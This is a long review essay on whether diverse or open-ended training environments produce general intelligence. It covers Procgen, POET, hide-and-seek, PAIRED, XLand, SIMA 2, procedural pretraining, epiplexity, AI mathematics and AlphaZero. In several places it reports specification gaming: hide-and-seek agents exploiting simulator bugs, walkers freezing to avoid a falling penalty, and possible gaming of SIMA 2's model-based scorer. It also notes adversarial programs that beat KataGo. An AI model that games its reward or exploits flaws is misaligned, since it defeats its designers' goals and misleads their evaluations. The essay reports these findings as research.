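Since the late 2010s, researchers have trained agents in varied simulated worlds to find out how much the variety contributes to skill. Most of these experiments are now old, and their networks were much smaller than today's language models. They are still useful because the researchers could change the range of worlds while keeping the rest of the training the same, which is hard to do with a large commercial system.

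### How many levels an agent needs

In 2018, researchers usually tested a game-playing agent on the levels it had trained on, so a high score could reflect either skill or memory. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two with the game CoinRun. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching obstacles. A program builds each level from a random number, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited.

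They trained some agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply. They trained every agent for 256 million time steps, then tested it on levels it had never seen. The table gives success rates for the better of the two network designs they compared.

| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
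| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

In CoinRun, an agent trained on only 100 levels played them almost perfectly but failed a third of the new ones. Training on more levels closed the gap with the same amount of practice, so the improvement came from variety alone. But agents with an unlimited supply saw about two million levels and did only half a percentage point better than those limited to 16,000. CoinRun is therefore good evidence that variety matters, but it gives little support to the idea that variety has to be endless.

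The number of training levels agents need depends on the game and the network. In a maze game from the same paper, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 87.5 per cent of new ones, and agents needed 128,000 mazes to reach 99 per cent. In CoinRun, the weaker network design reached only 87.6 per cent with 16,000 levels.

A year later, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to 16 games, known together as Procgen. Agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they played new levels as well as familiar ones. In many of the games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels also improved performance on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues suggest this happens because a large set contains levels of many difficulties, and what an agent learns on the easier ones helps it with the rest.

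In another Procgen experiment, agents always met the levels in the same order and started again from the first whenever they failed. In most games they became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. But when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

All these results concern new levels of a familiar game. Each Procgen agent trained on one game and was not expected to play the other 15. The level generators are also static in Jiang and colleagues' sense, because their designers fixed in advance what could vary. For example, CoinRun's generator always placed the coin at the far right, and when later researchers moved it, agents often ran past it.

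### Courses that grow with the walker

A generator that draws levels at random doesn't account for what the agent can already do. Clune's third pillar requires an algorithm that does. The best-known early attempt is POET. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) tested it on a simulated two-legged walker. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

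POET begins with flat ground and an untrained walker, and then repeats these steps:

1. When a walker scores at least 200 on its course, copy the course and randomly alter its obstacles, for instance by widening a gap or raising a stump.
2. Try existing walkers on the new courses. Discard any course on which the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy), and give priority to those least like earlier courses.
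3. Assign a walker to each new course, and keep training every walker on its own course.
4. At intervals, try each walker on the other courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.
5. When there are too many courses, retire the oldest.

In one example of step 4, POET copied a walker that had learned to shuffle on its knees on flat ground to a new course with small stumps. The copy kept tripping until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved it back to the flat course, where it reached a score of 349, compared with 309 for the kneeling walker after the same amount of further training. A person designing lessons in walking on flat ground would probably not include stumps.

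Wang and colleagues tested whether this roundabout route was necessary by training new walkers directly on courses that POET had created and solved, using the same training algorithm. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rough ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps. The walkers learned to approach the first serious obstacle and stand still, because that avoided the penalty for falling. This is deception in Lehman and Stanley's sense, since the score rewarded a habit that did not lead to completing the course.

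In a stronger comparison, walkers trained on a ready-made series of courses leading from flat ground towards the target course. This often worked for the easiest of three grades of difficult course but failed on the two harder grades. When Wang and colleagues switched off transfers, POET never solved a course of the hardest grade.

The comparisons favour POET in some respects. Every target was a course that POET had already solved, so they exclude any course that direct training could solve and POET could not. The computing budget for the ready-made series matched what POET had spent on the line of courses leading to the target, but excluded what it had spent on other branches. POET also cannot aim at a particular course, so it may never produce a walker for the one someone needs. The experiments show that a simple planned curriculum can miss useful stepping stones, but not that every planned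 curriculum would.

The original POET described courses with a handful of settings, such as gap width and stump height, and after about 20,000 iterations it almost stopped producing new courses that were both suitably difficult and solvable. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced those settings with small neural networks that can generate a landscape of any shape. It also measured novelty by ranking all the walkers by their performance on a course and treating the course as novel if the ranking was unusual, whereas the original compared obstacles. For example, a walker that lifts one leg high wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first among tall stumps.

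With these changes, new courses kept appearing throughout runs of 60,000 iterations, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. Each run took 12 days on 750 processor cores. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses taking longer to solve. They regard the algorithm as unbounded, but they expect even this version to run out of new courses eventually, because the world limits what a walker can physically cross.

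The walkers tended to specialise in particular courses, a less noticed result that matters more for the question of general intelligence. POET produced a growing collection of narrow experts, and no single agent had the variety of the whole collection.

### Opponents as a source of new tasks

Competition can also generate tasks, because every improvement by one side creates a problem for the other. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, had two teams play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Hiders earned a point at each step if the seekers could see none of them and lost a point otherwise, and seekers got the reverse. The hiders had some time to prepare while the seekers could not move. No reward mentioned boxes or ramps, but the teams went through six stages:

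| Stage | Strategy | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run | At the start |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place | After about 25 million games |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to climb in | About 75 million games later |
| 4 | Hiders move the ramps far away and lock them | About 10 million games later |
| 5 | Seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter | After 380 million games in total |
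| 6 | Hiders lock every box before building | Later still |

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. The fifth was possible only because the simulator mistakenly let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so a seeker standing on a box could hold on to it and travel with it. The last two stages, which look like the best evidence of open-ended growth, therefore depended on this mistake. The agents exploited other flaws too, and some hiders ran away from the play area while shielding themselves with boxes. Baker and colleagues doubted that play would go beyond six stages without changes to the environment, and called the game's range of strategies "inherently bounded".

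The researchers also tested whether playing hide-and-seek had taught the agents anything useful for other tasks. In five tests with the same objects and controls but different goals, they compared these agents with untrained agents and with agents that had been rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tests, which involved returning to a starting point, locking boxes in a hidden order and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the agents rewarded for exploring at counting boxes that had moved out of sight.

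The fifth test was to build a shelter around an object. Hide-and-seek agents had built shelters over many millions of games, yet they learned this task slightly more slowly than agents trained from scratch, and performed no better in the end. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were so entangled with the original game that the agents could not easily reuse them when trained on a new task. Impressive behaviour in a rich world is therefore weak evidence of general ability unless the agents are also tested outside that world.

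### Choosing worlds by regret

POET selects which courses to keep using score limits that its designers chose by hand. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) replaces these limits with regret, the difference between the best possible score in a world and the learner's actual score.

Nobody usually knows the best possible score, so their method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent. One network designs a maze, and both the learner and the second agent attempt it. The estimated regret is

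$$\text{regret}(\text{maze}) = U(\text{second agent}) - U(\text{learner})$$

where U is the score. Training rewards the designer and the second agent for high regret and the learner for low regret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching the goal earns up to 1 point, less a little for each step taken, and the designer can choose among three mazes.

| Maze | Second agent's score | Learner's score | Regret |
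|---|---|---|---|
| Already solved | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Just out of reach | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The designer gets a reward only for the third maze. A designer rewarded simply for making the learner fail would get as much reward for the impossible maze, from which the learner would gain nothing. A designer that placed walls at random would use all three.

Regret is also highest on the easiest maze that the learner cannot yet solve. If the second agent could also solve a much longer maze, but scored only 0.5 because it needed more steps, the regret there would be 0.5, so the designer would still do better with the shorter one. Once the learner masters the shorter maze, regret there falls to zero and the designer has to find something harder, which creates a curriculum automatically.

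Dennis and colleagues proved that if this contest reaches an equilibrium in which the designer and the second agent jointly respond as well as possible, the learner's strategy has the lowest possible maximum regret across all mazes. If success is also worth clearly more than failure, and some strategy solves every solvable maze, the learner's strategy does too. But contests between learning systems may not reach an equilibrium. The estimated regret is also zero for a solvable maze that defeats both agents, so PAIRED treats that maze as if it were impossible.

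The agents then attempted difficult mazes designed by people. PAIRED's agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40 per cent of trials and another called Maze in 18 per cent. Agents trained against a designer rewarded only for making them fail solved Labyrinth in 10 per cent of trials and never solved Maze, and those trained on random layouts solved neither. The method helped, but its agents still failed in most trials, even though these mazes had the same kinds of walls and the same rules as those in training.

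In games with opponents, a good curriculum has to choose the opponent as well as the world. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, a method that chooses the two together. For example, a learner's regret against a cautious driver might be 0.5 on both a straight and a winding track, while its regret against a reckless driver is 0 on the straight track and 0.9 on the winding one. The cautious driver has the higher average regret, so choosing the opponent separately on that basis would miss the most instructive race, which is against the reckless driver on the winding track.

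Regret can expose weaknesses as well as guide training. Samvelyan divided a simulated football pitch into 160 zones and searched for situations in which TiZero, a leading football-playing agent, did worse than a reference player. The search found many, including some involving offside. Even in a single game, an agent that usually wins can have weaknesses that ordinary matches seldom reveal.

### Billions of tasks in one simulator

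DeepMind tried much greater variety with XLand, a simulator that combines three-dimensional landscapes, objects, other players and goals. A goal might be to hold a purple cube while staying out of an opponent's sight. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) reported the first results. Each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, and the training process kept selecting tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for it.

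The agents could then earn some reward in every test task that a person could solve, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that they had never played. Unlike POET's walkers, each agent had broad skills. But earning some reward is a low standard, because an agent could meet it by moving objects around until it happened to satisfy the goal, and the researchers did see agents experimenting this way.

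The second version of XLand added hidden rules. For example, two objects might vanish when they touched, or turn into a third object that the agent needed. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team, describes AdA, an agent trained there on a pool of 25 billion task variants. AdA had several attempts at each task, and its network had a large memory that carried over between attempts, so it could experiment and use the results. On new tasks it improved within a few attempts, about as fast as human players, without any change to its weights.

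Of these experiments, AdA gives the strongest evidence for the view that varied training produces adaptability. The agent learned how to investigate unfamiliar rules, which is closer to general intelligence than any particular skill in hide-and-seek. Three things were important to this result: a very large and diverse set of tasks, a network with enough memory, and a curriculum that favoured tasks at the edge of the agent's ability.

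All the tasks still shared the same physics, kinds of object and grammar of rules. Hughes and colleagues estimate that AdA stayed open-ended for only about a month, and this shared structure may be why. Counting task variants can therefore exaggerate how open a world is. A menu with 10 choices at each of 10 steps allows 10 billion meals, but a cook who understands the 100 options has little more to learn from it.

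### Learning in generated worlds

A world model is a network that predicts what will happen next when an agent acts, so it can serve as a simulator that no one has to program. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 is a world model that turns a text description into a realistic scene an agent can move through in real time. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) reported what it called the first preliminary working example of an agent learning inside such a model.

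SIMA 2 is a version of the Gemini language model that plays video games by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. Most of its training data was recorded human play. The team then added reinforcement learning on tasks that could be checked automatically. They did all the training in commercial games and research simulators, and kept some other games back for testing.

One of these was Minecraft, where SIMA 2 succeeded in 26 of 50 kinds of task. Its predecessor, SIMA 1, had also trained on many games but was not built on a language model, and it succeeded in only two, digging up dirt and fighting a spider. Gemini's general knowledge evidently helped a great deal, although the two agents also differed in other ways. That knowledge was not enough without practice in acting. Ordinary Gemini models completed only 3.2 or 7.0 per cent of tasks in the training games, depending on their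 size, even after the team had worked hard on their instructions.

These figures are evidence against the idea that reading about the world is enough to act in it. They don't show that open-ended exploration is what's needed, because SIMA 2 got most of its practical skill from a fixed collection of recordings. The extra training also made SIMA 2 score lower than the original Gemini model, by about 8 per cent on a programming test, 15 per cent in mathematics and 20 per cent in science.

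In a further experiment, SIMA 2 learned from its own play in ASKA, a Viking survival game that it had not previously trained on. One Gemini model proposed tasks that seemed achievable, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model watched the video and scored each attempt out of 100. The team then trained SIMA 2 on the scored attempts and repeated the process. The agent at first reached the passing mark of 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. It eventually passed all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people with several hours' experience of the game.

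The same Gemini scorer supplied both the training signal and these results, so some of the gain may reflect skill at earning high scores from it. More convincing evidence comes from a separate check in which people guided the improved agent through the game's usual progression. It built a shelter within an hour, which the original SIMA 2 could not do. People still learn such games much faster. The team found it hard to measure beginners' performance because players stopped being beginners after two or three tasks.

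For the Genie 3 experiment, the SIMA Team trained the agent in generated city scenes and tested it in natural ones. A training task might be to find a lollipop in a sweet shop, and a test task to reach a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the nature tasks. The training transferred between worlds that look very different, but the skill was mainly finding and approaching things. Genie 3 is a trained model, so an agent inside it can encounter only what that model has learned to depict, including any mistakes in its physics. SIMA 2 also had a short memory and struggled with long tasks.

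Researchers have since shifted their interest towards environments made of language and software. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 2,000 publications and found that research on training environments had split into two branches. One builds on the knowledge already in large language models, and the other trains agents to generalise within a particular domain. The most striking 2026 result in unfamiliar interactive worlds, GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, came from the first branch.

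### What a robust agent must have learned

Experiments can show only that a certain kind of training worked. Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked what any successful agent must have learned, whatever its training. They concluded that it must have learned a model of the world, meaning information that could be used to predict the effects of its actions.

The first theorem, in Richens and Everitt's *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), applies to agents that must make good decisions as their setting changes. A doctor, for example, might have to choose treatments in hospitals with different patients, equipment and diseases. If the doctor's regret, the shortfall from the best achievable results, stays low across a large enough range of such changes, the doctor's choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of what influences what.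 If the doctor always chooses perfectly, the model is exact.

The proof assumes that the agent learns how each setting has changed, that no single choice is best in every setting, and that the agent's choice does not alter the conditions that determine how good that choice is. The last assumption excludes most of the agents in this section, because they constantly change their surroundings.

*General Agents Contain World Models*, by Richens, Abel, Bellot and Everitt (2025), covers agents that do act on their surroundings. It assumes a world with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and can reach from one another, and rules that never change. The agent must handle every goal made up of at most n stages, with a chance of success at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular result, an outsider can work out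 an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method uses an agent's choices between goals to estimate the probability implicit in its behaviour. Suppose a lever opens a door 70 per cent of the time. The agent is told to pull it 100 times and must use its first action to choose one of two goals: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. A competent agent will choose "more than" when k is 40 and "at most" when k is 90. It will switch when k is close to 70, and the switching point gives the estimate. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the formula limits the error to about 0.07 for goals of 101 stages and 0.007 for goals of 10,001. An agent that cares only about the immediate next step need not have a model of these probabilities.

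The theorems give a reason to expect that broad competence requires knowledge of how the world works, and that a large stock of memorised reactions will eventually fail. But they apply to a finished agent, whether it explored for years or read a fixed library, so they bear on training only indirectly. Passive observation often cannot show what causes what, so a learner needs either to intervene itself or to have records of others' interventions, such as those in human writing.

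The second theorem also guarantees a model only of the world in which the agent can achieve its goals. An agent that could achieve every goal in XLand would have to know XLand's rules, but might know nothing about chemistry. In the experiments, likewise, more variety reliably produced wider skill within the range of levels, obstacles, opponents or rules that the designers had set, but none of the agents developed general intelligence. SIMA 2 generalised furthest beyond its training worlds, and it was the only one of these agents that started from a language model.

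## Whether unpredictability itself helps learning

More varied worlds are usually also harder and less predictable, so the experiments with games don't show which of these properties helped the agents. The properties can occur separately. A list of a billion different sums is diverse but predictable to anyone who can add. A chess problem can be very difficult without involving chance. A repeatedly tossed coin stays unpredictable, but the only thing to learn about it is how often it lands heads. Researchers can isolate the effects of these properties with little compute by training language models on patterns that simple rules generate.

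### One grid rule at a time

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes in steps. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a next value of 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 rules. Under rule 54, for example, a cell flips if at least one neighbour is 1. The physicist Stephen Wolfram sorted the rules into four classes by what they do to a random starting row. In class I all the cells become the same, in class II they settle into simple repeating patterns, in class III they look chaotic, and in class IV they form complex structures.

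Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, trained many copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, each on the output of a single rule. They then retrained only each copy's input and output layers on new tasks. Two tasks were puzzles about coloured shapes that change from frame to frame. In the easy version only the colours change, while in the hard version the shapes also turn and move. The other tasks were to predict the moves of strong chess players and to find the best move in Nim, a game of taking objects from heaps.

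| Task | Measure of success | Correlation with the complexity of the rule's output |
|---|---|---|
| Easy puzzles | Speed in reaching 80% accuracy | 0.73 |
| Hard puzzles | Speed in reaching 80% accuracy | 0.39 |
| Chess | Final accuracy | 0.44 |
| Nim | Speed in reaching 20% accuracy | 0.63 |

Based on the squared correlations, complexity is associated with 54 per cent of the variation between models on the easy puzzles, but only 15 per cent on the hard ones and 19 per cent on chess.

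On average, chaotic (class III) and complex (class IV) rules helped more than uniform and repetitive ones, and class IV did best at chess. But some chaotic rules, such as 105, 146 and 150, did poorly on the hard puzzles and chess. Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is a "sweet spot" between order and chaos, and conjecture that creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity.

The claim that results peak at intermediate complexity has weaker support than the general trend that they improve with complexity. The main measure of complexity counts the distinct substrings in the data, so coin tosses would score near the top. A positive correlation with that measure supports the general trend but doesn't show a peak. The evidence for a peak is mostly the poor results from a handful of chaotic rules.

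None of these rules involves chance, so each row fully determines the next. Zhang and colleagues had expected this to make predicting one step ahead too easy, so they also trained models to predict five steps ahead. The extra difficulty did not help, and those models did worse on the later tasks. They also shuffled the rows, which left each row as complicated as before but no longer leading to the next. The models then learned the easy puzzles much more slowly, so the benefit evidently came from the connections between rows.

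Each model was trained on only one rule, so the experiment didn't test whether diversity helps. Nearly all the models eventually mastered the puzzles, so the puzzle results mainly measure how fast they learned. Most models never got above 20 per cent at Nim. These results fall far short of supporting the conjecture that complexity is all that intelligence requires.

### Rule-made data before text

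Later experiments used data generated by rules, often called procedural data, to prepare a model for ordinary text. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) cites a finding that, token for token, sequences from formal languages (sets of strings defined by rules) helped more than natural language in training a billion-parameter model. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) lists stranger cases, in which formal languages improved image-recognition networks and music improved language models.

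Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, began by testing very small networks on tasks such as finding a given item in a long list. On that task, networks that had first trained on correctly nested brackets reached 98 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for networks that had not. The researchers then shuffled the symbols within the best training sequences for each task. This kept the same symbols but made their order harder to predict, and the benefit disappeared. If unpredictability itself were useful, shuffling should have helped.

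The best rule also depended on the task. Brackets helped models find items in a list, and an automaton helped them add numbers written backwards. Larger models that first trained on a little procedural data reached the same loss with 55 per cent of the usual natural-language text, 67 per cent of the code or 86 per cent of the mathematics.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, added diversity by giving every training sequence its own rule. The patterns unfold on a 12-by-12 grid in which each cell has ten possible states, and a small random neural network supplies the rule. Memorising one rule is not enough, so a model has to work out each sequence's rule from the earlier frames. Training on 164 million tokens of these patterns before training on text lowered perplexity by 4 to 6 per cent in models of 1.6 and 3 billion parameters. (Perplexity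 is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain.) This helped more than a first stage of 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. The gains in reasoning were smaller, with the score on a test of school mathematics rising from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent when models had 32 attempts at each problem.

More complexity was not always better. Lee and colleagues measured complexity by how far a standard file compressor could shrink the data. The data that best prepared models for web text shrank to at least half its original size, and the best for code shrank to between 30 and 40 per cent. Web text shrinks to 60 or 70 per cent and code to 32 per cent, so it seems to help when the preparatory data is about as complex as the material that follows. Widening the range of possible rules also had limits. With ten or fifteen states per cell, extra data soon stopped helping, whereas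 with two states the models kept improving.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the variety of rules is one reason models learn so much per token from their patterns. This is plausible, but the CoinRun experiments give clearer evidence that diversity helps, because they varied the number of levels while keeping the amount of practice the same. In all these language experiments, the models still trained on human text after the rule-generated data.

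### Structure and randomness

A single score for complexity mixes what a learner could come to understand with what it could never predict. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate the two. They look for the program that gives the shortest total description of some data X, considering only programs that run within a time limit T:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \left\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}\!\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

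|P| is the length of the program in bits. The other term is the average number of bits still needed to record the data once the program has made its predictions. The length of the best program is the **epiplexity** of the data, which measures the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract. The bits left over measure the randomness that remains for that learner.

The table applies this to strings of a million bits.

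| String | Structure | Remaining randomness |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Almost none | Almost none |
| Coin tosses | Almost none | About a million bits |
| Output of a secure random-number generator with a secret 256-bit key | Almost none | About a million bits |
| Output of a rule with partly predictable patterns | Much more | Somewhere in between |

Rules produced both of the last two strings. An observer with unlimited time could find the generator's key by trying every one, then describe the whole output with a short program. No real computer can do this, so the output looks like coin tosses to any practical learner. Older measures of information assume unlimited computing power, so they don't distinguish what a rule determines from what a learner can predict.

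Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on three automaton rules, each of which takes only eight bits to write down. They gave language models a random row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15 each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so after 48 steps the pattern has only moved 48 places, and the models learned this almost at once. Under rule 54 they kept improving slowly as training went on, and they extracted by far the most structure. Rule 30 was the least predictable of the three, and the models made no progress on it because, much as with television static, they could find no pattern to learn.

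A rough way to estimate epiplexity is to add up, over all the training tokens, how far the loss is above its final value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trains on a million tokens and its loss falls steadily from 10 bits per token to 4. The total is three million bits. If the loss instead falls steadily to 4 within the first 10,000 tokens and stays there, the total is only 30,000 bits, because there was little to learn. If the loss never falls, the total is zero.

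Measured by a more exact method, web text had more epiplexity than the same amount of chess data, and small images had the least. The images contained the most total information, but over 99 per cent of it was random detail, such as exact pixel values. This may help explain why training on text produces more general skills than training on images.

Finzi and colleagues also tested difficulty with chess, training some models on records that gave a game's moves and then its final position, and others on records of the same games that gave the final position first. A model that sees the position first has to work out how the players could have reached it, so the data were harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. Models trained this way were as good at chess puzzles as the others, and much better at judging which side had the better position. The extra difficulty helped because a model could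 overcome it by learning more about the board. In the automaton experiment, predicting five steps ahead was harder but had no such benefit.

Epiplexity depends on the learner. A model with enough computing power to run rule 54 one step at a time needs to learn only the rule, and in one experiment the measured structure dropped abruptly once models had that much power. High epiplexity also doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful. A model could extract a great deal of structure from chess records without any of it helping with chemistry.

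### Novelty that never becomes useful

Zhu and Van Roy count knowledge as useful only if an agent needs it to earn its reward. By this measure, even an endless supply of new facts can add very little useful knowledge. In an infinite row of slot machines whose average payouts are unrelated, a player can keep discovering new payouts forever but only needs to know which machine to play, just as with ten machines. They prove that the useful knowledge behind a player's results, averaged over T plays, is at most log₂ T bits, which is about 20 bits for a million plays and 30 for a billion.

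The open-ended environment, an endless list of components, is as fixed as the slot machines, because the hidden value of each component never changes. The agent can keep learning indefinitely because it can combine good components, so each discovery adds to the value of earlier ones.

The agent also has to widen its search at the right pace. One standard method considers every component at once, acts on its guesses about them, and includes so many bad ones that its expected reward falls without limit. An agent that considers only the first 100 components can never use more than 100 bits of knowledge. The method that works starts with a short part of the list and gradually extends it. Endless learning therefore doesn't require a changing world, although this result covers only a very simple kind of choice problem.

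### Mathematics

Formal mathematics is a much richer world with fixed rules. Its axioms and rules of inference can fit on a few pages, and a computer can check every step of a proof. But in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it follows from the axioms.

One consequence is that proofs can be unmanageably long. No formula gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof of any provable statement with n symbols. If one did, a program could check every possible proof up to that length and settle every statement, which Church and Turing had ruled out. So however powerful a learner becomes, some provable statements will have proofs far too long for it to find.

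Mathematics is instructive because its results build on one another, not just because it is endless. The list 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3 and so on never ends, but someone who can count learns nothing from it. Momennejad and Raileanu base their theory on the idea that a finite set of basic operations, with rules for combining them, can generate an unlimited range of solutions. Finzi and colleagues give the smaller example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing itself. The rules of chess take up very little space, but the program's knowledge of how to play well takes up megabytes.

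In 2026, AI systems showed that much remained to be found in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents proved that the standard equations of fluid flow can produce unlimited speeds from a smooth start, under a smooth outside force. The agents reached the proof 88 hours after the first of them began work, and took another 17 hours to produce a version that the proof checker Lean could verify. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that six of the seven problems named in 2000 were still open before this proof.

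*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and in October released results on 372 of them, 63 per cent of which were full solutions. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

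These proofs are strong evidence that discovery doesn't require an unpredictable world, but they aren't evidence that a system can become a mathematician from the axioms alone, because the models had first learned from human data. The Navier–Stokes agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, and people chose the problem and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. How much the result relied on other mathematicians' work is also disputed. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working with Alpöge on related equations, questioned whether OpenAI had taken up a direction it learned about from them. OpenAI denies having seen their work before they published it.

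The agents also explored a great deal, sending 2.7 million messages on this problem alone, so the result weakens the case for unpredictable worlds but not the case for exploration.

The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), warns that people are using up fruitful open problems as if they were a non-renewable resource. There will always be more theorems to prove, but good questions might run out. A system that can only answer questions would then need someone to supply new ones, or would have to learn which questions are worth asking, which a proof checker cannot judge.

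### What animals need from a changing world

Biology offers a reason to doubt that a fixed, predictable world would be enough for general intelligence. In *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith defends the environmental complexity thesis, that cognition's function is to help an organism deal with a complex environment, meaning one in which it may meet varied conditions. Brains use a lot of energy, and an animal whose surroundings never varied could do just as well with a few fixed responses.

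Godfrey-Smith thinks variation favours cognition only when the varying conditions matter to the organism and are reliably connected to something it can observe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small water animal can grow spines and that predators arrive in half of all seasons. With spines it leaves 6 offspring in any season. Without spines it leaves 10 in a season without predators and none in a season with them. Always growing spines gives an average of 6, and never growing them gives 5. An animal that grows spines only when it smells predators in the water averages 7.5 if the smell is accurate 90 per cent of the time. If the smell is accurate only half the time, the average falls to 5.5, which is worse than always growing spines. The predators are equally unpredictable in both cases, but responding to the smell is the better strategy only when the smell is reliable enough.

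This is close to the distinction between structure and randomness, but adds that the structure must matter to the organism, which epiplexity does not measure. The thesis is about why cognition evolved, so it doesn't imply that an artificial learner needs a changing environment. A fixed record of a varied world can preserve many of the same reliable connections. Mathematics doesn't refute the thesis, because people do mathematics with brains that evolved to cope with a varied world, and the systems that produced the 2026 proofs learned from what those people wrote.

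## What reinforcement learning on games and language models shows

Board games, like formal mathematics, have a few fixed rules and an exact test of success. Reinforcement learning's first clear victories over the best human experts came in these games, with a series of Google DeepMind programs that relied less and less on human knowledge.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

DeepMind built AlphaGo by training a network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from their games, and then improving it through self-play. In March 2016 the program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. In the second game it made a move that, according to the network trained on human play, a human had about a one in 10,000 chance of choosing. AlphaGo chose it because a search through possible continuations, guided by what it had learned from self-play,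 rated the move highly.

AlphaGo Zero (2017) started from random play and used no human games. Before each move it searched through continuations, and the search usually found a better move than the network would have picked alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner, which made the next search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games, which predicted professional moves better but played worse.

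AlphaZero, announced later that year, used the same method for chess, shogi and Go, and beat a leading program at each. DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for every game, so the chess network could not play Go. Even within a single game, self-play can leave large gaps in a program's skill. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to defeat KataGo, a strong Go program built on similar principles. Their program won more than 97 per cent of games by provoking KataGo into blunders, which human experts could learn to do too.

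Advocates of learning from experience can infer from these game-playing programs that a system may surpass human skill without human examples, and that imitating people can hold it back. The programs don't show that a system needs an open world, because the board and the rules never changed. For advocates of controlled training, they show that a closed world with one fixed reward can produce strategies nobody had thought of. But none of them learned anything outside its game, so they aren't evidence that a closed world can produce general intelligence.

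The method also needed conditions that few real tasks offer. The rules of Go provide a perfect simulator that takes little compute to run, every game has a clear winner, and a copy of the program is always an opponent of about the right strength. AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games in three days, roughly 54 times as many as a person would play at five games a day for 50 years. Doctors and managers can't run millions of trials on patients or companies to see what works.

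### Rewards that a program can check

For language models, the nearest equivalent to winning a game is earning a verifiable reward. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) formally defines the simplest version, in which an answer earns 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise.

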